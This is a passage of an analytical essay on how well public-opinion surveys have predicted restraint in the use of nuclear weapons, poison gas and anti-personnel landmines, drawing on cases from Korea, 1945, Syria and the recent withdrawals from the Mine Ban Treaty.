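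In 2021, before the invasion, the two researchers gave 1,507 Russians a scenario in which Russia was losing a war with NATO in the Baltics and considered a limited strike to avoid defeat. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023) reports that respondents were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to similar strikes with conventional missiles, and that 28% would have agreed with a nuclear strike on NATO.

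In June 2024 they repeated the experiment with 1,600 people through the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, and 29% agreed. Almost the same share supported a strike on a military target in Ukraine to prevent the loss of Crimea (72% rejected it), and 36% supported a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea.

The one-point difference between 2021 and 2024 has a margin of error of at least three points either way, and more because each version of the scenario went to only some of the respondents. Support for nuclear use may therefore have risen or fallen modestly, but it did not surge. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* suggests that two changes may have cancelled out, because official talk made nuclear use seem more normal while the war made people more afraid of NATO's response. In that case, support would rise if the fear faded, so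 the stable figure doesn't show that the norm itself is firm.

Smetana and Onderco also argue that fear of retaliation can't fully explain Russians' aversion to nuclear strikes, because they rejected a strike on Ukraine as firmly as one on NATO. That is reasonable, but respondents may have expected NATO to respond to a strike on Ukraine too.

Results from Levada's ordinary polls are less stable. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that in April 2023, 29% said using nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified. The share rose to 34% in June 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent (2024), and to 39% that November, when only 45% were opposed. It fell to 24% in June 2025, with 65% opposed, according to the Levada Center's *Conflict with Ukraine* (2025). Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026) puts it back at 29% in June 2026.

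The first and last of those readings alone would suggest that nothing had changed in three years. The experiment also has only two readings, so it could have missed similar swings. A Levada sociologist quoted in UAWire's *39% of Russians justify possible nuclear weapon use in Ukraine, poll reveals* blamed the rise on leaders who kept raising the subject. If so, the effect was easy to reverse, because support fell by 15 points in the next seven months.

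The wording of the question matters even more. A month after 29% had said nuclear use could be justified, Levada asked people to choose between using nuclear weapons to win and never using them under any circumstances. In *On the Possibility of Using Nuclear Weapons in the Ukrainian Conflict* (2023), 10% chose use and 86% chose never. An earlier survey reported by the Chicago Council, an American research organisation, let people say that nuclear use would be justified only if the other side used nuclear weapons first. In that survey, 23% chose the conditional answer and 3% said nuclear use would be justified outright. Much of the support in the "could it be justified?" polls may therefore come from people imagining retaliation.

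It is harder to say whether any of this influences Putin. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has argued that the Kremlin would not use nuclear weapons for fear of losing public support. Smetana and Onderco think the Kremlin does care about opinion, noting that it polls constantly and seems to have delayed military mobilisation in 2022 because it feared a backlash. But it still mobilised. About two-thirds of Russians told Levada in June 2025 that they wanted peace talks rather than more fighting, and the war was still going on a year later. Opinion seems to affect how and when the Kremlin does unpopular things much more than whether it does them.

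In the same June 2025 poll, most people wanted talks but 74% supported the army's actions, so a majority against nuclear use might not be a serious obstacle. Russians who now reject a strike might back the government after one, as most Republicans did after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. People in a repressive state may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer in their home, though it isn't obvious which answer they would think safe, since official statements have been more restrained than television commentators.

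The Russian surveys show that several years of threats do not necessarily make a public eager for nuclear use. They can't establish that public opinion is why Putin has held back, because he might have done the same with 70% in favour, and the records that would settle the question are in Moscow.

### Rival explanations of non-use

These cases give some support to each of the usual explanations.

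Fear of retaliation is the most widely accepted explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons. It explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both had large arsenals, and it may well explain Russian caution towards NATO. It explains much less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, when the Soviet Union had only just tested a bomb, or in Vietnam.

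Tannenwald found that fear of setting a precedent barely appears in the records from the Korean War and appears more in those from the Vietnam period. Americans in modern experiments give this fear as one of their main reasons for opposing nuclear use, so the surveys may be measuring a concern that wasn't on leaders' minds in Korea, the war in which they came closest to using the bomb.

The atomic bomb's limited military value mattered to the Joint Chiefs during the Korean War. But Tannenwald noticed that officers tended to see good targets if they favoured using the bomb and none if they opposed it. Truman's reluctance had also slowed planning for battlefield use, so the army was badly prepared for it. A norm can make a weapon less useful in practice, which then looks like a separate reason for not using it.

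Concern for reputation is the clearest reason for nuclear restraint in the Korean War records. Moral norms appear in Truman's recollections and in Ridgway's judgement that using nuclear weapons for anything other than retaliation or national survival was "the ultimate in immorality", but both men gave these accounts afterwards, when the view was respectable. Reputation and norms are hard to separate, because a strike damages a country's reputation only if others already think it is wrong.

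Tannenwald argues that the pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, though the taboo does not explain everything. The cases support the weaker claim that a norm made nuclear use politically difficult and other factors then determined whether leaders ruled it out.

Goddard and Larkin argue that survey researchers have sorted these explanations too crudely into the rational and the moral. Fear of retaliation, for example, covers both how much damage the enemy could do and how likely the enemy is to do it. Small, accurate nuclear weapons can affect the two differently. Leaders might be more willing to strike with them, because a limited attack would probably bring a limited reply, or the weapons might make threats more believable and so deter everyone. Precise weapons also weaken moral objections based on civilian deaths rather than on principle. Goddard and Larkin cite one estimate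 that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older missiles, and perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones.

Goddard and Larkin's larger complaint is that experiments treat the norm as fixed. In their view, people live with several conflicting norms, such as the ban on nuclear use and the duty to defend one's country, and argue about which applies. The meaning of a norm can therefore change without anyone openly attacking it. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a moral reason to build more precise weapons. Anti-nuclear campaigners who call the bomb the most "indiscriminate" weapon ever made are open to the same reply today. Goddard and Larkin compare this with assassination, which became easier to defend as "targeted killing" once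 drones made it precise.

Researchers who found 80% of respondents opposed to "nuclear weapons" would have no warning of such a shift if those respondents were picturing Hiroshima. Goddard and Larkin suggest presenting respondents with competing norms and asking them to explain their answers. Sagan and Valentino's 2025 experiment partly does this by including opposing arguments. But Goddard and Larkin doubt that surveying the public is worthwhile, partly because a question about a "precise" nuclear strike could lead people to see such strikes as acceptable. They would rather study officials and use wargames.

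The criticism is persuasive about the long run, but reinterpreting a norm is hard. Eisenhower and Dulles had the whole American government behind them when they tried to make people see atomic weapons as ordinary ones, and according to Tannenwald they had clearly failed by the late 1950s. In 1958 Eisenhower noted that about half of Americans, and as much as two-thirds of the world, opposed his policy of relying on such weapons.

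### How little zero events can prove

A long record without nuclear use feels like strong evidence that the risk is small. Suppose there have been 30 crises since 1945 in which a leader could plausibly have used a nuclear weapon, and that each carried the same independent chance, p, of use. The probability of getting through all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

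(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So after 30 crises without a single use, a risk of almost 10% per crisis is still compatible with the record. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of crises. Very different risks would often have produced the same history:

| Chance of use in each crisis | Chance of no use in 30 crises | Chance of at least one use in the next 10 |
|---|---|---|
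| 1% | 74% | 10% |
| 2% | 55% | 18% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% |
| 10% | 4% | 65% |

It would take about 300 crises without use to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

The figure of thirty crises is illustrative, and a stricter definition of a crisis would leave fewer. With ten, the bound rises to 26%. Starting the count just after 1945 also leaves out the one war in which nuclear weapons were used. Counting that war as a 31st case raises the bound to about 14%. But if the norm has grown stronger, the risk today is lower than the average over the whole period, and a forecaster with other good reasons to think nuclear use unlikely should combine them with the record.

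No crisis since 1945 has ended in the use of nuclear weapons, so there is no case of use to compare with the cases of restraint. This is the larger problem for surveys, and better polls can't fix it.

### The four tests

The nuclear record doesn't support using the level of approval in surveys to predict nuclear use. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea when 28% of Americans were in favour, or later when 40% to 50% were. Russia has not used it either, while support there has ranged from 3% to 39%, depending on the date and the question. In the one case that fits, August 1945, the poll was taken after the bombing. More than half of Americans approve of a nuclear strike in some modern survey scenarios. That share is a poor estimate of how often a president would order a strike, but it could be a fair estimate of how many people would accept the order.

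The experimental measures match the nuclear record better when they are used to rank weapons. Americans rate nuclear weapons below every other weapon in the munitions-factory experiment, and Russians are more averse to them than to conventional missiles. The United States bombed Vietnam heavily with conventional weapons but used no nuclear ones, and Russia has fired conventional missiles at Ukraine throughout the war but no nuclear ones. The rankings therefore match actual use for this one weapon, but norms may not be the reason, since the risks of retaliation and of angering allies also discourage nuclear use in particular.

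The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. Military targets may have made the bomb more acceptable to the public in 1951. Truman recoiled from bombing cities, while a concentration of troops at Kaesong first attracted Eisenhower's interest in 1953. Like survey respondents, leaders also considered whether the weapon would work. But the standard scenarios omit the reaction of allies, which is prominent in the records from Korea. And although danger to American troops reliably raises support in experiments, it did not lead Truman, Johnson or Nixon to use the bomb.

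The choice of question matters most for durability. Of the two 1945 polls, only the October one, which asked about future use rather than the August bombings, pointed to the restraint that followed, though it is easy to pick the right poll 80 years later. Americans' approval of the bombings has since dropped, to 57% in Gallup's 2005 poll and 35% in a recent Pew survey quoted in *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945*, though the Pew survey offered a "not sure" option that earlier polls lacked. Presidents left the bomb unused throughout that decline, so non-use did not depend on the public first coming to regret Hiroshima.

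## The chemical weapons record

The history of chemical weapons includes both restraint and use, so it allows comparisons that the nuclear record doesn't. Armies on both sides used poison gas in the First World War, killing more than 90,000 people and injuring about a million. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, points out that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines were also first used on a large scale in that war and soon became standard equipment. Gas did not, and armies used it in only a few of the roughly 200 wars fought between 1918 and 1990.

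American pollsters also asked about gas during a war in which the government could have used it. These polls came before any decision about using gas, unlike the 1945 polls on the atomic bomb, which came after the bombings.

### Gas and the war with Japan

American disapproval of using gas against Japan fell from 75% in September 1944 to 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June, according to the National WWII Museum. During those months American troops took heavy losses at Iwo Jima and Okinawa. The decline is a close historical parallel to the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, in which support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk.

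Some of the fall in opposition may come from question wording. The March question asked about using gas to shorten the war. *Fallout* (2023), a chapter in a history of American wartime attitudes, reports that 40% said yes and almost 50% said no to a June question about using gas to reduce American casualties. The museum's 54% may come from a different question, but opposition had fallen a great deal on either figure.

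*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, in which 24% favoured using gas first and 67% favoured it only in retaliation. At most 25% of the public approved of using gas that September, so the soldiers, who expected to fight Japan, were hardly keener to start a gas war than civilians were. Only about one in ten soldiers rejected gas altogether. Most of the rest seem to have supported the ban only as long as the enemy kept to it, which is well short of a taboo. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons.

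Senior officers, like the public, were becoming more willing to use gas. Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) traces their arguments. In December 1943, after more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service asked his superiors to start using gas. After Iwo Jima, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to use it on Okinawa. On 29 May 1945 he proposed using it against the last Japanese strongpoints, to "drench them and sicken them". General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" on Japan itself.

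*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) treats Marshall as a case of two norms in conflict. Drawing on psychological studies of trade-offs, Dolan argues that a taboo can stop restraining someone who also feels bound by a competing duty. Marshall's competing duty was presumably to his own soldiers, the same duty at stake in the standard nuclear scenario.

### Why the generals did not get their way

Fear of retaliation is enough to explain restraint until May 1945. The Army turned down the 1943 request mainly because Germany might respond by using gas against the coming invasion of France. Marshall later said that the British had blocked the use of gas on Okinawa because they feared that Germany, in its last weeks, might use it in Europe.

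That fear ended with Germany's surrender on 8 May. Japan had produced 7,500 tons of chemical agents, compared with America's 135,000, and no longer controlled the air. Army planners expected only limited retaliation, mostly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. So for the last fourteen weeks of the war, the United States could have used gas with little risk to its own people.

Doubts about whether gas worked are harder to judge, because they followed the interests of each service. The Navy, which hoped to win by blockade, considered gas less effective than high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound". The Army Air Forces preferred to go on bombing cities. Officers in Korea who favoured using the bomb likewise tended to see good nuclear targets. A reader who had trained at a chemical warfare school wrote to the magazine that gas needs clear weather and almost no wind. Bernstein,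 in *Poison Gas*, agreed that the problems were serious, but replied that Marshall and MacArthur did not seem to worry about them, perhaps because they planned to drop the gas from the air well before their troops attacked. Even Marshall argued only that gas would be useful, not that the invasion depended on it, so restraint meant giving up fairly little.

The strongest obstacle in those fourteen weeks was probably the late Franklin Roosevelt's June 1943 pledge that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas unless its enemies used it first. Japanese commanders had already used gas in scattered attacks in China, which would have given him a pretext, but he kept his word and issued warnings instead. His known opposition discouraged planners from working on the idea. When Marshall revived it, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, reminded him of the pledge on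 20 June 1945. Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman.

Truman therefore never had to refuse. A survey experiment can't represent this kind of restraint, in which subordinates don't ask because they expect a refusal or an embarrassing argument.

Winston Churchill had no such conviction. In mid-1944, after German flying bombs began hitting Britain, he wanted to drench German cities with gas and called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic". His military advisers told him that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing and bring retaliation on Britain. He gave way but complained that he could not prevail "against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to gas warfare. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion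 Girard Dorsey's history of the subject, concludes that the Allies may have cited the law but had other motives for holding back.

The National WWII Museum thinks that the government took public opinion "very much" into account, and Bernstein agrees that openly reversing Roosevelt's policy would have been politically dangerous. But the Army's planners took encouragement from the same polls. Their June 1945 paper cited considerable public demand for gas and proposed "a program of education" to overcome the remaining prejudice. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, expected public pressure to use gas as casualties rose. A poll showing 40% support could therefore look like a constraint or an opportunity, depending on the scruples of the official reading it.

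The war ended before anyone tested this. Bernstein thinks Truman might have yielded if it had continued into the winter, because he was less secure than Roosevelt and less committed to the pledge. That is a guess, but the polls were moving in that direction.

Instead, Truman used a weapon that he later called "far worse than gas". *Fallout* contrasts the 40% of Americans who supported using gas in June with the 85% who approved of the atomic bombings in August, and infers that most Americans had no idea what an atomic bomb meant. That is probably true, but the August poll followed the bombings. If Truman had used gas in July and Japan had then surrendered, approval of gas might also have been very high.

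### Syria and the red line

The experiments on nuclear and chemical weapons measure whether people would accept a government breaking a norm, while events in Syria tested whether governments would defend a norm that somebody else had broken.

In 2012 President Obama warned that a chemical attack by the Syrian government would "cross a red line". That December, 73% of Americans wanted the military to stay out of Syria's civil war, but 63% said they would support involvement if President Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons on his own people (ABC News, *Few Back U.S. Military Role in Syria*, 2012). In April 2013, Americans favoured military action by 45% to 31% if Syria's use of the weapons was confirmed (Doherty, *Possible chemical weapons use by Syria has influenced public support for action*, 2013). In a May poll listed by the survey archive PollingReport, 66% said that convincing evidence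 of such attacks on civilians would justify force.

A chemical attack in the suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013 killed more than 1,000 people, by the opposition's count. The previous December, pollsters had found 63% support for U.S. military action. Within two weeks of the attack, the same pollsters found 36% support and 59% opposition, according to Langer Research Associates' *Six in 10 Oppose U.S.-Only Strike on Syria* (2013).

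The December question was about getting involved, while the later one was about American missile strikes. When the pollsters added British and French participation, support rose to 46%, still 17 points below the December figure. Most people thought there was clear evidence that the government had used chemical weapons, the Pew Research Center's director of political polling told Connecticut Public (2013), so disbelief doesn't explain the gap either. Surveys tend to overstate support for starting a war, and here the same pollsters, asking about the same country, overstated it by 17 to 27 points.

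Americans still cared about chemical weapons. In Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Syrian Airstrikes Surges* (2013), about 60% agreed that the United States must act to show that using them is unacceptable. Only 42% of those people favoured air strikes on Syria, so roughly a quarter of the country held this view and also favoured strikes. Overall, 28% favoured strikes and 63% opposed them.

Most people seem to have judged the strikes by their likely effects. Three-quarters expected them to make things worse in the Middle East. In Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion Runs Against Syrian Airstrikes* (2013), a third thought they would be likely to discourage the use of chemical weapons, and half thought they would not. Someone could firmly hold the norm that their own country should never use gas and still reject a strike that looked dangerous and useless.

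Britain's House of Commons had already voted against military action. Obama asked Congress for authorisation, then on 10 September asked it to postpone the vote while Russia and the United States negotiated the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. Pew Research Center's *Public Backs Diplomatic Approach in Syria, But Distrusts Syria and Russia* (2013) found that 67% approved of the delay, although only 26% expected Syria to give up the weapons. In Obama's handling of the crisis, 49% saw leadership and a willingness to adapt, while 35% saw weakness and inconsistency. Any audience cost for not carrying out the threat was therefore probably small.

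Public opinion plausibly made it harder for Obama to win support for the strikes in Congress, whose members had to face voters. But the Russian offer also gave him a better outcome than missiles could have produced, and polls can't show how much each did to prevent the strikes.

In April 2017, after another sarin attack, President Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian air base without asking Congress. According to PollingReport, 56% of respondents within a week favoured air strikes in response to Syria's use of chemical weapons, up from 32% when the same question was asked in September 2013. The hypothetical polls of 2012 and 2013 therefore predicted poorly whether Americans would want a strike, but fairly well whether they would accept one that a president had already ordered. Republicans reacted similarly to the bombing of Iran in June 2025.

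### Chemical weapons since 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping or using the weapons. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces went on using gas. A joint team from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack of April 2017. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In 2024 they attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to the Islamic State.

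In May 2024 the American State Department determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. It also accused Russia of using riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, which the Convention forbids, probably to drive soldiers out of fortified positions. That November the OPCW reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but its task did not include identifying who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies the allegations.

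The evidence on Sudan is thinner. In May 2025 the United States said that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the civil war, and imposed sanctions. It published no evidence at the time, and Sudan's government denied the charge.

Tear gas blurs the boundary of the norm against chemical weapons. Police forces use it legally on crowds, and American forces used it on battlefields in Vietnam. A commander who starts with tear gas in a trench can move to more harmful agents in small steps, but a survey question about "chemical weapons" probably makes respondents think of mustard gas or sarin rather than this gradual escalation.

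### Whose opinions the surveys measure

Nearly all of the survey evidence on chemical weapons comes from citizens of democracies, most of them American, while recent users of the weapons have been undemocratic governments. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017) lists Japan in China in the 1930s, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq in the 1980s and the recent attacks in Syria and Iraq. Russia and, if the American finding is right, Sudan now belong on that list. No survey of Americans could have predicted Assad's use of chemical weapons, and nobody could have run an honest poll on the subject in Damascus.

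Public opinion still has some influence in such countries. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) describes how Russian leaders denied poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny while President Putin publicly endorsed the norm against chemical weapons, and it credits this with leaving half of Russians sceptical that anyone had poisoned him. Leaders would have less reason to lie if they thought nobody cared. But lying was easy and let them keep the public's approval without giving up the weapon, so the norm affected what the government admitted more than what it did.

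When a ruler doesn't share the norm and can manage opinion at home, restraint has to come from abroad. The relevant surveys are then those that ask foreigners whether they would punish an attack, and the Syrian case shows that support for punishment can fall sharply once people face its consequences. EuropeNow adds that no one could use international law to penalise the leaders who ordered the attacks in Iraq and Syria.

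### What the chemical record says about each test

The level of public support for using a weapon is the weakest test in this record of whether polls predict restraint. Opponents of gas outnumbered supporters in every wartime poll, and the United States did not use it, which is consistent with such a link. The United States also did not use the atomic bomb in Korea when 40% of Americans supported doing so, the same share that supported using gas in June 1945. Nobody knows, however, whether 60% support would have changed either decision.

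Polls may also overstate opposition. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, estimated that 10% to 17% of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. If a similar share did so in 1945, the public may have been almost evenly split that June, though this is speculative because the survey took place three generations later.

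The experimental ranking of weapons roughly matches how often armies have used them. In the munitions-factory experiment by Allison and colleagues, Americans disliked chemical weapons much more than cluster or conventional ones and a little less than nuclear ones. Armies have used conventional weapons in every war since 1918, chemical weapons in a few, and nuclear weapons in one. Availability explains some of this order, since almost any state can get chlorine and very few can build a nuclear bomb. The United States in 1945, the clearest case of a government with both weapons, contradicts the ranking because it dropped atomic bombs and kept its gas in storage.

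The wartime evidence on sensitivity to casualties is better than anything in the nuclear record. Casualties made the public more willing to use chemical weapons, and they had the same effect at about the same time on Marshall and on Porter, the chief of the Chemical Warfare Service. They apparently didn't change Roosevelt's position, and nobody asked Truman. A survey might therefore predict quite well when officers will start asking for a forbidden weapon, but much less well whether they will get it.

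A forecaster in 1945 would have been most wrong about how long the norm would last. Disapproval of using gas had fallen by 21 points in nine months, and if that trend had continued, it would have been about 40% in December, during an invasion of Japan. The war ended before the invasion took place. The United States ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but its air force was dropping chlorine within months.

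## The landmine record

The norm against anti-personnel landmines is much younger than the norms against gas and nuclear weapons, and it developed and weakened publicly within thirty years. An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, touches it or comes close, and it may still work decades after the war ends.

### A ban without the largest armies

In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict mines through talks under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Every state had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines refused, so the talks produced only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around the need for unanimity. At the end of a 50-state conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The negotiations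 took place outside the UN's disarmament bodies, so no single government could veto the text. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Members promise never to use, develop, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they can't exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. The ban covers only mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, according to a committee report from the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament. Mines built for vehicles remain legal, as do charges that a watching soldier fires by hand.

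Much of the pressure for a ban came from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price describes one of the campaigners' main techniques as grafting, which meant attaching the new cause to rules that people already accepted, such as the rule against weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike. They also compared mines with poison gas. Campaigners had earlier needed to justify a ban, but now governments that wanted mines had to justify keeping them. This quickly persuaded a great many governments, though many of them had no hostile neighbour and gave up little by signing.

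### Restraint by states that never signed

Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that the treaty also changed the conduct of states that refused to join. Bower reasons that once most countries have renounced a weapon, using it does some damage to even an outsider's reputation, so outsiders change their behavior. The United States is the best example. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, transferred none until 2024, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stayed out of the treaty because it wanted mines for the Korean peninsula, yet it paid more than any other country for humanitarian mine clearance.

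The record on use is weaker evidence than it looks. Mines mainly help a defender slow an advancing army, and American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq spent most of two decades fighting insurgents who had no such army, so they had little need for mines. The record on production and trade is better evidence, because a government at peace can still make and sell mines. Demand must also have fallen once most countries had promised not to buy mines, but that would itself be an effect of the treaty.

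Bower's effect did not reach every country outside the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, found extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, neither of which has joined. Among members, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Finland destroyed the last of its one million mines in 2015, and Poland finished destroying a slightly larger stockpile in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Destroying a million weapons is a much stronger commitment than signing a declaration, and a forecaster could reasonably have taken it as proof that both countries would stay in the treaty permanently.

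### Five exits and a suspension

In 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, dense Russian minefields played a significant role in blunting Ukraine's counteroffensive, according to ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank. The minefields were part of a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long. Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, had been using anti-personnel mines since 2022. Liang (2025) reports in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that in November 2024 Ukraine reaffirmed its commitment to destroy its remaining 4.3 million Soviet-era mines and also received its first shipment of mines from the United States.

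On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, to give their armed forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states became the first countries to leave, in December 2025. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

The treaty's exit rule helps explain the timing. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. The rule is meant to stop countries from dropping the ban when they most want to, but it also gave worried governments a reason to leave in peacetime. ICDS points out that Ukraine's predicament showed its neighbours what would happen if they waited, so they left while they lawfully could.

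In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when it joined. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but ICDS finds the argument hard to sustain because this treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension that December. It is unclear how heavily Ukraine is using mines. ICDS calls its use intensive, while UN News (2025) reports only indications of new use on an uncertain scale in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently by drone.

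American restraint weakened in the same period. President Biden made an exception to his own export policy to supply Ukraine with mines. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's restrictive 2022 policy. American forces may now use mines anywhere in the world, and regional commanders may decide when to lay "non-persistent" types, which the treaty also bans. The new policy may not lead to use, since President Trump also loosened the rules in 2020 and American forces laid no mines as a result. But it shows that two decades of restraint by a country outside the treaty depended on instructions that one official could cancel.

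Other governments reacted mildly. At their December 2025 meeting, the treaty's members recorded their "regret" over the withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, which had launched the treaty, also expressed regret but blamed Russia. The departing states had made a mild response easier by promising to keep protecting civilians and by presenting their decision as a response to an emergency. But members had promised to give up mines under any circumstances, and claiming that a dangerous neighbour justifies them directly contradicts that promise. The disagreement is therefore more than a dispute about how to apply the norm, although it can sound like one. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found that norms usually survive disputes of that kind.

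Casualty figures are a poor measure of what governments do, because they can rise even in a year when nobody lays new mines. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary of the latest Landmine Monitor by the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. About 84% of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition. But half of the casualties were in two countries, Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar had 1,891, and both sides in its civil war lay mines. Syria had 1,602, and a co-author of the Monitor told Associated Press, in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), that the rise there came from people returning home after the war.

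### What the public thought

Finland's decision to leave the treaty is the most fully documented. According to the Finnish parliament's defence committee, the military had not recommended giving up mines when the country joined in 2012, so there was disagreement from the start that Finland's perfect compliance did not reveal.

In 2022, Finland's parliament had before it a citizens' initiative to leave the mine ban treaty, and the defence committee questioned officers, officials and arms manufacturers for its opinion, *Utlåtande FsUU 17/2022 rd* (2022). The Finnish Defence Forces saw no capability gap. They explained in a June statement (Puolustusvoimat, 2022) that directional charges fired by a watching soldier had replaced the mines, and that drones would cover ground the troops couldn't see. Finland stayed in the treaty, although Russia had invaded Ukraine more than three months before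 the statement.

A later initiative gathered over 50,000 signatures, including those of prominent figures in foreign and defence policy, according to The European Correspondent's *We want our mines back*. That was enough to reach parliament but amounts to less than 1% of Finns. The Greens opposed leaving the treaty, while the Social Democrats and the Centre Party deferred to the military's assessment, the Finnish newspaper Suomenmaa reported in *Ottawan sopimuksesta irtaantuminen ei ole läpihuutojuttu*. When the government consulted on its bill in April and May 2025, public authorities and companies favoured leaving and most non-governmental organisations opposed it. The summary on Hankeikkuna (2025), the government's project website, also records complaints that the underlying studies were secret. On 19 June parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, AFP reported in *Finnish MPs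 approve withdrawal from anti-mine treaty* (2025).

It looks as though a small, well-connected group asked for mines first, the authorities were then persuaded, and the larger parties followed the military. The wider public had little time to weigh in. The Finnish peace organisation SaferGlobe objected in its *Statement on the Finnish government proposal to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that the decision came before a proper democratic debate. Human Rights Watch describes the parliamentary approval in all five countries as formal but rushed. In the Baltic states, only about a hundred days passed between the ministers' announcement and the formal notice of withdrawal.

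It is much harder to establish what most Finns, Poles or Balts thought about mines before 2022. Survey researchers seem to have asked about mines far less often than about nuclear weapons. *Citizens in the turmoil of world politics* (Wass, Aunesluoma and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Finns on security policy from 12 to 14 March 2025, days before the Baltic and Polish announcement. It has sections on NATO, Ukraine, national defence and nuclear weapons, but none on mines.

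Without comparable polls from before the war, nobody can tell whether public opinion predicted the exits. The governments' decisions are compatible with weak support for the ban in 2021, which would have been a useful warning, and with strong support, which would have been false reassurance. It would be circular to infer from the exits that the public had never cared much about the ban. Polls taken after the governments announced their decisions would not settle the question either. Wass and colleagues note that citizens are willing to change their views when parties reframe a policy, so a late poll might, like Gallup's in August 1945, mostly measure people's acceptance of something already done.

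### Two base rates

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. Five of the treaty's 166 members in mid-2025 later left, a base rate of 3%. MAG counted 162 members in November 2026. Lebanon had recently joined, so this count means that no sixth country had left.

The figure is very different for the countries most exposed to Russia. Of the six European NATO members in the treaty that border Russia or its ally Belarus, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left, and Norway stayed.

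| Group | Members in mid-2025 | Left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the treaty | 166 | 5 | 3% |
| European NATO members bordering Russia or Belarus | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| All other members | 160 | 0 | 0% |

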